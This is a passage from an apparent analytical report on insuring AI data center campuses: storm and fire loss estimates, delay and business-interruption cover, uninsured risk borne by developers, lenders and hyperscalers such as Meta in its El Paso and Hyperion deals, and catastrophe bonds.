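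Swiss Re's estimate for one site is far higher, at close to $10 billion. Jimmy Keime, its head of engineering and nuclear, gave Reuters that figure in March 2026 and said a full loss was very unlikely, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Global insurance premiums from data centres expected to rise to $24.2 billion* (2026). Ten billion dollars is roughly equal to a year of data center premiums worldwide, and is more than 9% of the $107 billion that all natural catastrophes cost insurers in 2025.

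No recorded loss comes close to Keime's figure, which is more than twelve times the total of all the claims Allianz analyzed. The figure therefore depends on a scenario, and the article gives neither the storm's yearly probability nor the site's value. A $10 billion loss would be a quarter of the property on a finished campus worth $40 billion, and a tornado crossing several halls full of servers could plausibly cause that much damage. On a $10 billion campus, the same loss would mean almost total destruction.

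In September, Insurance Business' *2026's calm cat year is luck, not a trend* also put the maximum loss scenario for one large site at roughly $10 billion. The report came from the reinsurance industry's annual meeting in Monte Carlo, where Swiss Re was among the speakers. It may therefore repeat Keime's estimate, so it is weak evidence that anyone else has reached the same number.

### Campuses that share a storm

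Developers also build campuses close together. Swiss Re says they are putting several sites within a radius of about 20 miles in Abilene, Texas, and in Virginia, and Swiss Re Institute describes sites 10 to 20 miles apart in narrow corridors. This gives them access to the same power lines, workers and suppliers, but also exposes them to the same weather.

The risk that one storm damages several campuses depends on the kind of storm. The tornado in the example, with its six-mile path, could not hit both campuses if they were 15 miles apart. A tornado with a 30-mile path could, but only if both lay along it. However, one storm system can produce several tornadoes, and its hail and straight-line wind can cover a much wider area than any of them. Swiss Re's worst case for Texas is a tropical cyclone whose wind and floods damage many campuses and the infrastructure they share.

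A hailstorm that hits several campuses could cost a great deal without destroying any of them. If it did $200 million of damage at each of six campuses worth $10 billion apiece, the total would be $1.2 billion. If each campus's owner had to pay the first $100 million, the owners and the insurers would each pay $600 million in total. Higher insurance limits would not help these owners, because each loss is already well below the existing limit.

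The main problem for an insurer is that a cap on each site does not cap its loss from the whole cluster. An insurer that risks up to $250 million at each of ten neighboring campuses could lose up to $2.5 billion in one cyclone. MS Amlin has built a database that tracks clusters of data centers and supporting infrastructure such as power plants. Martin Burke, MS Amlin's chief underwriting officer, warned that this build-up of exposure could restrict capital for AI infrastructure if insurers are slow to manage it.

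An insurer can respond by capping its exposure to a whole area. If it will risk up to $250 million at one campus and $1 billion within 20 miles, four campuses insured to the limit use up its capacity there, and a fifth gets nothing from it however well the buildings are designed. The same campus could still get the full $250 million in a county where the insurer has no other exposure. Building in storm-prone states can therefore make cover scarcer even if no campus is worth more than before, because insurers that cover the earlier campuses have less to offer later ones.

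## Lost revenue from delays and outages

A fire or storm can keep a campus from earning income long after workers have cleared the debris. Owners can insure that income, but adding it to a policy reduces the total limit that insurers will sell.

### How insurers calculate lost income

Delay in start-up cover is for projects being built, and business interruption cover is for finished ones. Both require physical damage that the policy covers. Reed Smith's *Data Centers* (2025) explains that business interruption cover protects income only while such damage interrupts the business. Delay cover pays nothing if a hall opens late because the utility hasn't connected it to the grid.

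In the law firm Simmons & Simmons's basic calculation for a late opening, the insurer counts the days of delay that insured damage caused, subtracts a waiting period, and multiplies the remaining days by the income lost per day. The waiting period works like a deductible, and a maximum indemnity period caps the number of days. According to a briefing paper from Marsh, the insurer also subtracts any delay that an uninsured event caused at the same time.

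Let *D* be the days of delay from insured damage, *U* the days that an uninsured problem would have caused anyway, *W* the waiting period, *M* the maximum period after it, and *i* the daily income. Then

payment = *i* × min(*M*, max(0, *D* − *U* − *W*)).

The policy also has to define income. Indian insurer Go Digit's *Digit Marine Delay In Start-Up Policy Wordings (Commercial)* offers a choice between covering lost gross profit and covering the fixed costs and debt payments that the owner can no longer meet. Either way, it also pays the owner's extra costs from the delay. A lender mainly needs the debt payments covered, but an owner who wants to cover the full profit has to insure a larger sum.

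### A hall that waits for a transformer

Suppose a developer has a tenant for a new 50-megawatt (MW) hall in Northern Virginia. In the first half of 2026, landlords there were asking $160 to $185 per kilowatt per month for 10 MW or more, according to the property firm CBRE's *Colocation Insights* (2026). At $170, the hall would earn $8.5 million a month, or about $279,000 a day.

On the day the hall is due to open, a fire destroys its main transformer, which lowers the voltage from the grid to a level the building can use. A new one takes 50 weeks to arrive and another six weeks to install and test, so the hall opens 392 days late and the developer loses $110 million in rent. If the policy has a 60-day waiting period and pays for up to 365 days after that, the insurers cover 332 days of lost rent, or $93 million, and the developer bears the other $17 million.

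Allianz Commercial's *Q&A* (2026) gives waits of up to 50 weeks for transformers and up to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and isolates electrical circuits. The transformer figure may be optimistic. Power Magazine reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers in mid-2025. According to ColoradoBiz, the wait for transformers that connect a power plant to the grid had passed 160 weeks by early 2026. These estimates probably cover different sizes of transformer, and the largest campuses, with their own substations and turbines, are more likely to need the larger ones.

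| Wait for the transformer | Days late | Rent lost | Insurers pay | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 392 | $110 million | $93 million | $17 million |
| 128 weeks | 938 | $262 million | $102 million | $160 million |
| 160 weeks | 1,162 | $325 million | $102 million | $223 million |

The developer could buy a longer maximum period or keep a spare transformer on site. With a spare, the hall would open six weeks late, which is within the waiting period, so the insurers would pay nothing for lost rent. Some owners who can't wait buy second-hand equipment or substitutes from suppliers with no record in data centers. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that this practice is believed to have contributed to several failures.

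Uninsured delays can also reduce the payment. If the utility would not have supplied power to the hall until 90 days after the planned opening, the insurers would owe rent for only 242 days, or $68 million. So $25 million depends on when the hall would have opened without the fire. Simmons & Simmons says that settling such claims takes a detailed analysis of the construction schedule. The example is realistic, since CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026) reports that developers must wait for grid connections.

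### Why delay cover reduces the limit

Marsh can place its highest limits, $8 billion to $9 billion, only for projects without delay-in-start-up cover. Sedat Kunt told ENR that once an owner asks for this cover, "the capacity starts shrinking." Marsh's usual limits are much lower, but delay cover isn't the only reason, because many owners wouldn't need $8 billion anyway.

At ordinary rents, a delay would have to last for years before the lost rent almost equaled the cost of construction, as Kunt says it can. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) puts the average cost of the most demanding builds at $14 million to $16 million per MW, while the Northern Virginia rents come to about $1.9 million to $2.2 million per MW a year. The rent lost in a one-year delay would therefore be 12% to 16% of the construction cost, and the delay would have to last at least six years for the two to match. Kunt may have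 been thinking of leases with much higher rents, or of a tenant that cancels a long lease because the building is late.

Even so, a much shorter delay could produce a very large claim. At $15 million per MW, a $10 billion campus has about 667 MW of capacity, and at $170 per kilowatt a month it earns $1.36 billion a year in rent. Suppose, as before, that a fire destroys $50 million of equipment in a shared substation. Without delay cover, the claim is at most $50 million. If the fire makes the whole campus open two years late, the lost rent is $2.7 billion. If the policy covers the full delay, the claim would exceed a $2.5 billion limit even though 99.5% of the property is undamaged.

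Capacity shrinks partly because, with delay cover, one substation fire could make insurers in the top layer of the tower pay in full, when they would otherwise almost never pay. They can protect themselves with a longer waiting period or a separate, lower cap on lost income. Marsh's Nimbus facility first offered American projects $365 million of delay cover, which would replace about three months' rent on this campus.

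Delay cover is getting harder to obtain as projects add their own power plants, according to Insurance Day's *Data centre insurance challenges are beginning to mount up*. But Marsh notes that many big technology companies finance their own projects and don't need to buy it. They can use insurers' capacity for physical damage instead. A developer whose lender requires delay cover doesn't have that option, so two owners could be offered very different limits on identical campuses.

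### Outages without insured damage

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, surveys operators every year about their most recent serious outage. Power was the main cause of 45% of these outages in the 2025 survey, a figure Swiss Re cites in calling power supply the largest driver of business interruption risk. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 56%.

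The rise of 11 percentage points may mean little, because only 96 operators answered the question in 2025 and 85 in 2026, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. Donnellan and colleagues regard the 2025 result as unusually low. The surveys also count outages without measuring what they cost. Allianz Commercial ranked power failure fourth among the causes of insurance claims by cost, behind fire, natural catastrophes and deliberate acts such as crime.

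One reason for the difference may be that many power failures don't lead to an insurance claim. Uptime doesn't count the grid as a cause, because it expects a data center to keep running when the grid fails. The usual causes are failures in the generators, the switches that transfer the load, and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over in the first moments. A switch can stick once, cut power to a hall, and work normally an hour later. If nothing is damaged, a standard property policy doesn't pay for the lost income. Equipment breakdown insurance can cover some of these losses, but the owner has to check that it covers every kind of machine on the site.

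A cooling failure can also shut down a data center without damaging it. In late 2025, a maintenance mistake shut down the cooling at a CyrusOne data center and interrupted trading on CME's exchanges for 11 hours. Even if the heat had ruined some servers, a policy with a 24-hour waiting period would have paid nothing for lost income. Swiss Re warns that a city short of water could cut a data center's supply, forcing it to shut down to protect its equipment. Such an outage might last for weeks without damaging anything.

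Failures at a supplier or utility are even harder to insure. Contingent business interruption cover pays for the income lost, but *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty* (Wilde, 2026) warns that insurers often put a low sublimit on it or attach restrictive conditions. The example campus earns about $3.7 million a day, so a $100 million sublimit would cover about 27 days of lost income. If a storm wrecked a distant substation and the utility had to wait a year for a transformer, the campus owner would bear most of the loss.

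Operators also owe customers credits against their bills when uptime falls below the level promised in their contracts. Insurance Times reports that coverage for these credits is often limited because operators owe them regardless of who is at fault for the downtime. An insurer that covered them in full would in effect guarantee the operator's performance, and the operator would have less reason to prevent outages.

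Some customers take legal action after an outage. A 2017 data center outage cost British Airways an estimated £80 million and led to legal action against CBRE, which managed the facility, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Boom Fuels Rising Fire, Water And Business Interruption Losses*. After a 2021 fire in Strasbourg, a court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to pay two customers €250,000 because it had not provided the backups it promised.

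### Where claims are likely to be disputed

Wilde, a lawyer at Bracewell, thinks business interruption cover is the most likely to end in a dispute. The owner has to show that the policy covers the damage before the insurers owe anything for lost income, so a small disagreement about a broken part can decide a very large claim. Property policies often exclude some kinds of water intrusion, floods, faulty construction and design, and gradual deterioration, according to Law360's *Key insurance coverage considerations for AI data centers*. If a cooling pipe bursts, the insurers may blame a bad weld or slow corrosion, while the owner may call it an accident.

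If a hacker switched off a data center's cooling pumps and the servers overheated, both the property insurer and the cyber insurer could refuse to pay. Many property policies exclude cyberattacks, and a cyber policy may not cover physical damage.

The two sides may also disagree about when the loss ended. Under the traditional American wording that Wilde describes, cover lasts for a "period of restoration", which ends when the owner has restored the damaged property. The claims firm Sedgwick describes another wording, under which cover continues until the effect on the business ends or the maximum period runs out. If the 50-MW hall reopened after a fire but stayed empty for nine months because its tenant had left, $76.5 million in rent could depend on which wording the developer had bought. The developer could probably find a new tenant sooner in the current market. CBRE puts vacancy in the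 main American markets at a record low of 1.4%.

The British wording in AXA's *Delay in start-up section* treats the business as having started once the owner takes over any part of the works that can earn revenue. Read literally, this could end the delay cover for all the other halls when one is handed over, so the owner of a phased campus would need different wording. Even if the operating policy takes over without a gap, it may be less generous. Gallagher's *Five insurance gaps that emerge at data center handover* gives the example of delay cover that allows 12 months for repairs and an operating policy that allows only six.

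### Why hyperscalers keep much of this risk

The credit rating agency AM Best says business interruption may be the most important coverage for data center owners. But hyperscalers keep much of this risk in their own captive insurers, and S&P Global Ratings expects that to continue.

S&P says a developer's lost income is fairly easy to insure because the lease states the rent. A hyperscaler's loss is harder to insure because it depends on how much computing the campus was doing, how much power it was using and how much work the company's other data centers could take over. If those data centers had room, the company might lose no sales and only pay more for electricity and network traffic. If they were full, it might have to turn customers away in several regions. To check the claim, an insurer would need to estimate what the whole network would have earned without the accident.

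AI training is an extreme case because a company that trains a model for its own use has no customer paying for that work by the day, and so has no obvious daily income to put in the formula. A power failure could still waste a lot of expensive computing. Donnellan and colleagues note that such failures could be costly even if no end user notices them.

### What past losses show

In FM's 15-year record of data center losses, fire accounted for 10.9% of the losses but 42.3% of their cost, according to Swiss Re. The average fire therefore cost about six times as much as the average loss from all other causes combined. Liquids caused nearly 24% of the cost, including 9.3 percentage points from sprinkler leakage and about 10 from leaks in newer cooling systems.

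Water damage was the most common cause of Allianz Commercial's claims, but fire cost the most. Allianz also found that business interruption added more to the cost of claims than anything else. That is plausible after a fire, because the owner has to clean or replace equipment the smoke reached as well as whatever burned. Fires that started during hot work, such as welding, have cost between €50 million and €100 million.

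Most outages are much shorter than the repairs after a fire. Uptime found that 55% of the publicly reported outages it tracked in 2025 were resolved within 12 hours. A data center's insurers may therefore pay nothing for many brief power failures, then pay more for one fire than for all its other claims combined.

### Batteries beside the servers

Lithium-ion batteries have made fires harder to contain. *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (Bizo, 2026) focuses mainly on thermal runaway, a chemical reaction that releases heat and spreads from cell to cell. Some of these batteries produce their own oxygen as they burn, so the inert gas that many data centers use against fires can delay the reaction only by minutes. Firefighters have to cool the batteries with water for an hour or more, and the water can ruin electronics that the fire never reached.

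Data centers usually put UPS batteries in a separate room with walls that resist fire for two hours. Some new designs put smaller battery units in the server racks, with no such wall between them and the computers. A fire there and the water used to fight it immediately threaten the most valuable equipment in the building. Bizo recommends limiting the energy stored in each rack and considers more stable batteries part of a full solution.

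A fire in South Korea shows the risk of keeping batteries and computers in the same room. On September 26, 2025, a UPS battery caught fire in a fifth-floor computer room at the National Information Resources Service, a government data center in Daejeon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Form Dedicated Investigation Team for National Information Resources Service Fire*. Swiss Re describes the battery as a rack unit, but the Korean reports don't, so the fire is only indirect evidence about the new rack designs.

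The gas fire-suppression system discharged but had little effect, and firefighters limited their use of water to protect the computers (The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*). They took 22 hours to put the fire out. Officials first counted 647 government systems out of service, and The Asia Business Daily later reported a revised total of 709. Only 96 of the original 647 were damaged, according to New Kerala. The other 551, or 85%, stopped but were not damaged.

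When a fire damages one tenant's servers in a shared data center, a neighboring tenant may lose just as much income. But because the neighbor's own property is intact, it might have to rely on contingent business interruption cover, which has lower sublimits.

Full recovery took 95 days. The data center first estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, or about $44 million. Government auditors later put it at 351.1 billion won, almost six times as much, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Their figure included costs to society that no property policy would cover. The auditors found that unlicensed subcontractors had been replacing the batteries without switching off the power to the battery rack. Five months earlier, an official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone.

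### Liquid cooling and the limits of old records

Traditional servers draw 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, while AI servers can draw more than 100. Liquid cooling makes that possible, but it brings pipes, pumps and hundreds of connections into rooms full of electronics. Swiss Re worries about contractors who have never installed such large pipes in a data center. The glycol in the coolant can also burn at high concentrations and temperatures (FM's *Downtime doesn’t compute at AI data centers*).

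Construction Owners' *Proactive facility operations key to reducing data center loss risks* describes a small leak in Britain that let water into an electrical room, shut the site down for 24 hours and affected tenants across Europe.

FM's percentages are therefore a poor forecast for the new campuses. If liquid losses doubled and nothing else changed, their share of the total cost would rise from 24% to 39%. Fire's share would fall from 42% to 34%, although fires would cost as much as before. The percentages also don't show how large a single loss could be. Even a total loss at the average data center FM insured in early 2026 would cost far less than the destruction of one hall full of the newest servers.

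Uptime's surveys have a similar limitation. Donnellan and colleagues say that most very large AI sites opened too recently for their analysis to focus on them, and that the causes of failure there are not yet well understood. Some operators built AI training sites quickly, with little backup equipment, using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining. These sites could fail more often than the older data centers in the surveys, although newer projects seem to be adding more backup.

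The finding about human error is the most likely to apply elsewhere. In the 2026 survey, 89% of operators that had suffered a serious outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Backup equipment offers limited protection against such errors, because people have to maintain it too. The Korean fire and the CyrusOne outage both began during maintenance.

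## Who bears the losses that insurance does not cover

When a loss exceeds the insurance limit, the owner of the damaged property bears the rest. If the owner can't pay, its lenders may lose money too. Two campuses with identical buildings and policies can therefore put different people at risk, depending on who owns the property and who lent to the owners.

### One tornado, two kinds of owner

Suppose a tornado does $5 billion of damage to the hypothetical $10 billion campus. The owner pays the first $100 million, the insurers pay their full limit of $2.5 billion, and $2.4 billion is left over. (The example leaves out servers and lost income, which would make the loss larger for both kinds of owner.)

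If a hyperscaler owns the campus, it pays the $2.4 billion from cash or new borrowing, and its shareholders bear the cost. Its bondholders lent to the whole company, so its other businesses can still repay them. The company can also spend the money on a newer site instead of rebuilding.

A developer usually sets up a special-purpose company that owns only the campus. Suppose this company borrows $8 billion, the developer invests $2 billion, and a hyperscaler leases the finished buildings. The lenders can claim the company's assets but not the developer's other property. After the tornado, the company has $2.5 billion of insurance money and half a campus, worth $5 billion.

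The developer can then add $2.5 billion and rebuild, or walk away and leave everything to the lenders. If it rebuilds, it spends $2.5 billion to recover a stake worth $2 billion, so walking away is cheaper. The lenders recover $7.5 billion of their $8 billion. In general,

lenders' loss = max(0, debt − value left − insurance money − guarantee payments).

The value of the surviving half is the hardest part to predict. If the tenant leaves and that half sells for only $3.5 billion, the lenders lose $2 billion instead of $500 million. A tenant guarantee could shift that loss to the tenant, but only if it applies after a storm.

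| Who pays | Hyperscaler owns | Developer owns | Developer owns, tenant guarantees the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Hyperscaler | $2.5 billion | nothing | $0.5 billion |
| Developer | none involved | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Lenders | nothing | $0.5 billion | nothing |

### Self-insurance and captives

A company self-insures when it plans to pay for losses itself, either directly or through a captive. Suppose the hyperscaler's captive sells it a $2 billion policy for losses above what the outside insurers cover. After the tornado, the captive pays $2 billion and the parent pays $500 million, including the deductible. The group still loses $2.5 billion, because it owns the captive.

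If the captive had reinsured 75% of its policy, reinsurers would pay $1.5 billion and the group would bear $1 billion.

A captive without reinsurance can still be useful. It collects premiums from each part of the group, so money is set aside before a loss. It also builds up engineering and claims records that the group could later use to persuade outside insurers to offer more cover. It can issue a policy when a contract requires one, though a lender may not accept it.

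Snape compares hyperscalers to ExxonMobil and Chevron, which have long insured their own deepwater projects when they couldn't buy enough cover. The comparison works well for a campus that a hyperscaler owns, because both kinds of company have many other sites whose profits can pay for the loss of one. Swiss Re Institute points out that offshore energy companies also base their insurance limits on probable maximum loss (PML).

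A hyperscaler may not know how much risk it is keeping, because lost computing is harder to value than an oil platform's lost output, which can be valued at the market price of oil. The comparison with oil companies is weakest for leased campuses, where the company with the most money may not own the damaged buildings. In that case, the contracts determine whether it has to pay.

### Why lenders want full cover

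S&P's Patricia Kwan told Snape that lenders want insurance for a campus's full value and often resist limits based on an estimated maximum loss. During construction, a lender's security is an unfinished building that brings in no rent. The lender earns only interest however well the project does, but could lose a lot if a storm destroys the building.

An $8 billion limit on the developer's campus would repay the lenders even after a total loss. The additional $2 billion needed for full cover would protect only the developer.

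We can use the earlier storm simulation to roughly estimate what the uninsured risk should cost the developer's lenders. Of the 20,000 simulated years, three had losses of $5 billion and one had a loss of $10 billion. With a $2.5 billion insurance limit, the lenders would lose $500 million in each of the $5 billion years and $5.5 billion in the $10 billion year. Averaged over all 20,000 years, that is $350,000 a year, or about 0.004 percentage points of interest on $8 billion of debt.

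A lender that trusted the model could therefore bear the average loss at almost no cost. A lender that refuses probably doubts the model or has too much money in one campus. Insurers give the same reasons for limiting their cover. Blum and Lederer cite reports from March 2026 that investors, including Blackstone, had turned down data center debt because the projects had too little insurance.

Rating agencies have reinforced the demand for full cover. For bonds backed by mostly complete data centers, S&P Global (2024) expects the owner's insurance to cover at least the full cost of rebuilding, and generally requires at least 12 months of business interruption cover. It usually counts a policy only if the insurer is rated at least BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, so a policy from an unrated captive would not normally qualify. If the cover falls short and the bond has no other protection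 against the loss, S&P may lower the bond's rating.

Those criteria are hard to meet on a $20 billion campus, because nobody sells that much insurance for one site. Swiss Re Institute wants lenders to accept insurance limits based on PML, as they already do for petrochemical plants and power stations. It says that in recent data center financings, the companies backing the projects have covered the remaining risk with guarantees, and it names Meta, Google and Nvidia among these sponsors.

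### Meta's guarantee in El Paso

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a venture with the investment manager BlackRock to build a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $14 billion, and the venture is raising $12.5 billion in debt.

Meta will lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend to 20. But the bonds run until 2048, and rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that a tenant can refuse, according to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). To cover this gap, Meta provides a residual value guarantee, a promise that the property will be worth at least a stated amount, which starts at about $13 billion and declines. If certain conditions are met in the first 16 years of the lease, Meta pays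 the difference between that amount and the property's fair value.

The venture bought little insurance relative to the development cost. Zhitong Finance's *Meta (META.US) and BlackRock (BLK.US)'s $14 billion data center*, citing people familiar with the deal, puts the limit for property damage at $427 million during construction and $450 million once the campus is operating. The operating limit is about 3% of the development cost. The venture also has $218 million of cover for rent lost through construction delays.

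The limited capacity of the insurance market, which Zhitong Finance blames, can't fully explain why the venture had only $450 million of cover. Its broker was Marsh, whose limits on the biggest data centers are usually $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, so the owners could almost certainly have bought several times as much. They may have had a low estimate of the probable maximum loss (PML), but $450 million would pay for the loss of a whole building only if the campus had more than 30 buildings of equal value. More likely, they relied on Meta's promises instead of buying more cover.

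Marsh arranged insurance for Meta and was also a technical adviser to BlackRock. According to Zhitong Finance, a legal adviser warned that a broker working for several parties to a deal may have a conflict of interest.

If a tornado did $5 billion of damage to the finished campus, the insurers would pay at most $450 million. S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin said Meta must cover a gap of up to $450 million after the insurers have paid, according to Zhitong Finance. Even if she meant $450 million on top of the insurers' payment, $4.1 billion of the loss would remain.

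Meta's announcement doesn't list the conditions of the residual value guarantee, so it is unclear whether the guarantee would cover that $4.1 billion. Meta gave a similar guarantee for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. Perera (2026), in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, a self-published study of that deal, says the guarantee can take effect if Meta doesn't renew its lease, or after certain terminations, defaults and bankruptcies. S&P concluded that the guarantee would repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases of non-renewal. But a tenant that doesn't renew normally leaves a working building behind, so S&P's conclusion is little evidence of what the guarantee would repay if the campus were destroyed.

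The bondholders are more exposed during construction. According to Zhitong Finance, S&P warned that Meta can end the El Paso lease without penalty if a severe disaster delays the campus by more than 18 months. A delay that long is realistic, since the average wait for a power transformer was about 29 months in mid-2025. If Meta left, the insurance for damage and delay would pay at most $645 million, about 5% of the debt. The bondholders would also have the surviving buildings and any borrowed money the venture hadn't spent, but S&P noted that they have no direct claim on the campus.

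### Other ways to protect lenders

Hyperion's lenders have more insurance. Blum and Lederer cite reports of $4 billion of cover, about 13% of the $30 billion at which they value the campus. The lenders also have a larger guarantee, which starts at about $28 billion, according to Perera. The Star's *Meta seeks data centre financing for AI deal* (2025) reported that Meta's offer of a guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

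Some of Meta's other promises could matter more after a storm. *Study*, another self-published analysis, by findvalue23, says Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if construction is late, and gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also covers construction costs above 105% of the budget, so on a $27 billion budget the venture would bear the first $1.35 billion of any overrun. Meta would pay for most of a large uninsured loss during construction if the contract counts storm repairs as an overrun. Otherwise, the venture and its bondholders could bear that loss.

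A developer without Meta's resources has to rely more on its tenant. Related Digital and Blackstone are building a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan for the software company Oracle, with $14 billion of debt. According to the rating agency KBRA (2026), Oracle must start paying rent on a fixed date and can't end the leases over construction delays. Related Digital's parent company has given a limited guarantee during construction, and about 12% of the budget is set aside for unexpected costs.

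| Campus | Debt | Reported property cover | Main support for lenders | Rating of the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso | $12.5 billion | $427 million, then $450 million | Meta's leases and guarantee | A+ from S&P, AA- from Fitch |
| Hyperion | $27.3 billion | $4 billion | Meta's leases and guarantee | A+ from S&P |
| Michigan | $14 billion | not given by KBRA | Oracle's leases, a limited developer guarantee | BBB from KBRA |

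Blackstone is a sponsor of one large project two months after it reportedly refused to lend to others. The projects it turned down may have had weaker leases, which could explain the different decisions.

Bank letters of credit are another option. Under its 2024 criteria, S&P accepts them if they are large enough to pay down the debt when a project isn't finished on time. During construction, it gives no credit for a "hell-or-high-water" lease, which requires the tenant to pay rent whatever happens. It also gives no credit for a tenant's promise to buy back an unfinished building, because a company with a good credit rating may still fail to carry out a construction commitment.

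### When the tenant insures itself

A lease also determines who has to buy the insurance. According to Mondaq, the most common arrangement for data centers is that the landlord insures the building for its replacement cost and the tenant insures its own equipment. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant also insures the building and pays for taxes and maintenance. Clifford Chance says bond investors prefer triple-net leases because they make the landlord's income almost fixed.

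Large tenants often ask for the right to self-insure. A hyperscaler can argue that it is more creditworthy than most insurers, so a policy would add cost without adding security. But the landlord then relies solely on the tenant's promise to pay. If the building burns down, no insurer assesses the claim under a regulated process, and in a dispute the landlord has to bring a contract claim against its main customer.

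The tenant's finances may also weaken over a 15- or 20-year lease. Mondaq describes leases that allow self-insurance only while the tenant's net worth or credit rating stays above a certain level. Below that level, the tenant has to buy ordinary insurance. Landlords can also ask for a parent company's guarantee, yearly audited accounts and a right to act if the tenant's finances deteriorate. S&P's criteria allow self-insurance only in limited cases, for highly rated tenants with similar safeguards.

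Those safeguards assume that the tenant can buy insurance when it needs it. A tenant that loses its rating while leasing several $20 billion campuses would have to buy far more cover than insurers sell on one site, at a time when it is short of money. A lease could instead require the tenant to deposit cash or a letter of credit as its rating falls, starting well before the cutoff.

Self-insurance also concentrates risk in places with many data centers. If a storm struck several campuses that one tenant had promised to repair, their landlords would all make claims on that tenant. An insurer would have passed some of that risk to reinsurers.

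### Effects on credit ratings

Kwan told Snape that the sponsor or developer ultimately bears the risk on the uninsured part of a campus, and that the ratings of the data center's debt reflect this. S&P rated the El Paso bonds A+, only one notch below Meta's own AA-, even though insurance covers about 3% of the cost, which suggests that a strong sponsor can almost remove the effect on ratings. Gosselin called the deal "a very robust structure", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*.

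Clifford Chance finds that bonds fall below investment grade when the tenant is unrated or the hyperscaler's support is missing, capped or delayed until rent begins. The bondholders then keep the construction risk, so a low insurance limit should matter much more to them than to bondholders who have that support.

The El Paso bonds paid about 7.5%, roughly half a percentage point more than Hyperion's had nine months earlier. The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre* attributes the weak demand to a glut of AI debt and doubts about whether the spending will pay off, so the smaller insurance limit may not be the reason for the higher rate.

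More insurance could still be worth buying if it lowered the interest rate enough. At the hypothetical campus, an extra $2.5 billion of cover for the rarest losses cost about $19 million a year, equal to 0.15 percentage points of interest on $12.5 billion of debt. For comparison, Clifford Chance describes two similar projects whose bonds were priced about 0.2 points apart, probably in part because one had a hyperscaler as its direct tenant. In El Paso, the extra layer would cost more because it would start at a much lower level of loss and so pay out more often.

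Sponsors' ratings could also suffer if their guarantees accumulate. IFR reports that Moody's analysts warned that large leases reduce a technology company's flexibility if conditions change quickly. But S&P counts Meta's residual value guarantee for Hyperion as zero when it assesses Meta's debt. The guarantee can still be valuable to Hyperion's bondholders, because a payment may be unlikely but very large.

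Insurers' ratings face less pressure. S&P Global Ratings expects no near-term effect on them because individual insurers still keep only a modest amount of risk on each site. The caps that leave owners with uninsured losses therefore also protect insurers.

Insurers can also lose money on a campus as lenders. AM Best points out that they may hold data center debt as an investment, through private credit funds or other financing. Suppose an insurer has a 10% share of the $2.5 billion tower on the developer's campus and also owns $400 million of the campus's debt. After the $5 billion tornado, it pays $250 million in claims and loses another $25 million on the debt. If the tenant leaves and the lenders lose $2 billion, the insurer's loss on the debt rises to $100 million. An insurer that counts only its policies toward its cap on the site would miss the loss on the debt.

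### Who can afford the loss

Meta could pay for the uninsured $2.5 billion without much difficulty. The loss would be about 2% of its planned capital spending for 2026, which it raised to between $125 billion and $145 billion in its first-quarter results, according to Catenaa. Losing all of Hyperion would be far more serious. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta has raised the estimated cost of the campus to more than $50 billion and owns the expansion alone. The campus's cost is more than a third of the 2026 budget, before counting any lost income.

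The money hyperscalers budget for capital spending isn't available to cover losses, and they have already committed much of their future income to leases. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had $969 billion of future lease commitments at the end of 2025. About $662 billion of that was for leases that had not begun, so it wasn't yet on their balance sheets. These companies can absorb one multibillion-dollar loss, but several during a downturn in AI spending would be harder to absorb, especially for those with the most debt.

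A company that owns a single campus has much less room to absorb an uninsured loss. The El Paso venture's debt equals 89% of the development cost. If the venture repaid $12.5 billion in equal yearly amounts over 20 years at 7.5% interest, it would owe about $1.2 billion a year. Perera reports that S&P expects Hyperion's income to be 1.12 times its debt payments. At the same ratio, the El Paso venture would have about $150 million a year left after debt payments and would need 17 years to save $2.5 billion.

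BlackRock's funds could put in more money after a disaster. But like the developer in the example, they would have little reason to pay for repairs that cost more than their stake was worth, unless a contract required it.

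## Capital from outside conventional insurance

Lenders that can get neither enough insurance nor a strong guarantee want someone else to take the risk. Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that brokers and a large property insurer told the Financial Times that insurers had turned to hedge funds and other investors because of lenders' demands. These investors would take on the risk through insurance-linked securities (ILS), whose holders lose money if a specified insured event occurs.

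### How a catastrophe bond would cover a campus

The best-known of these securities is the catastrophe bond. Suppose an insurer wants protection against the part of any tornado loss between $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion at the hypothetical $10 billion campus. It sets up a separate company solely to provide that protection. The company sells $1 billion of three-year bonds to investors and puts the money in a trust, which holds safe assets such as US Treasury bills.

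The insurer pays a premium of, say, 3% a year, or $30 million. Investors receive the premium plus whatever the trust earns. If the trust earns 4%, they get $70 million a year.

The contract also has a trigger, which means investors lose money only if a tornado does more than $2.5 billion of damage. If a tornado does $3.2 billion, the trust pays the insurer $700 million and investors get back the remaining $300 million. If no tornado exceeds the trigger in three years, investors get everything back. In the earlier storm simulation, losses exceeded $2.5 billion in 4 of 20,000 years, so the chance of a payout to the insurer during the life of the bond is about 0.06%.

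A hyperscaler's captive could use a bond in the same way to pass on some of the risk it keeps.

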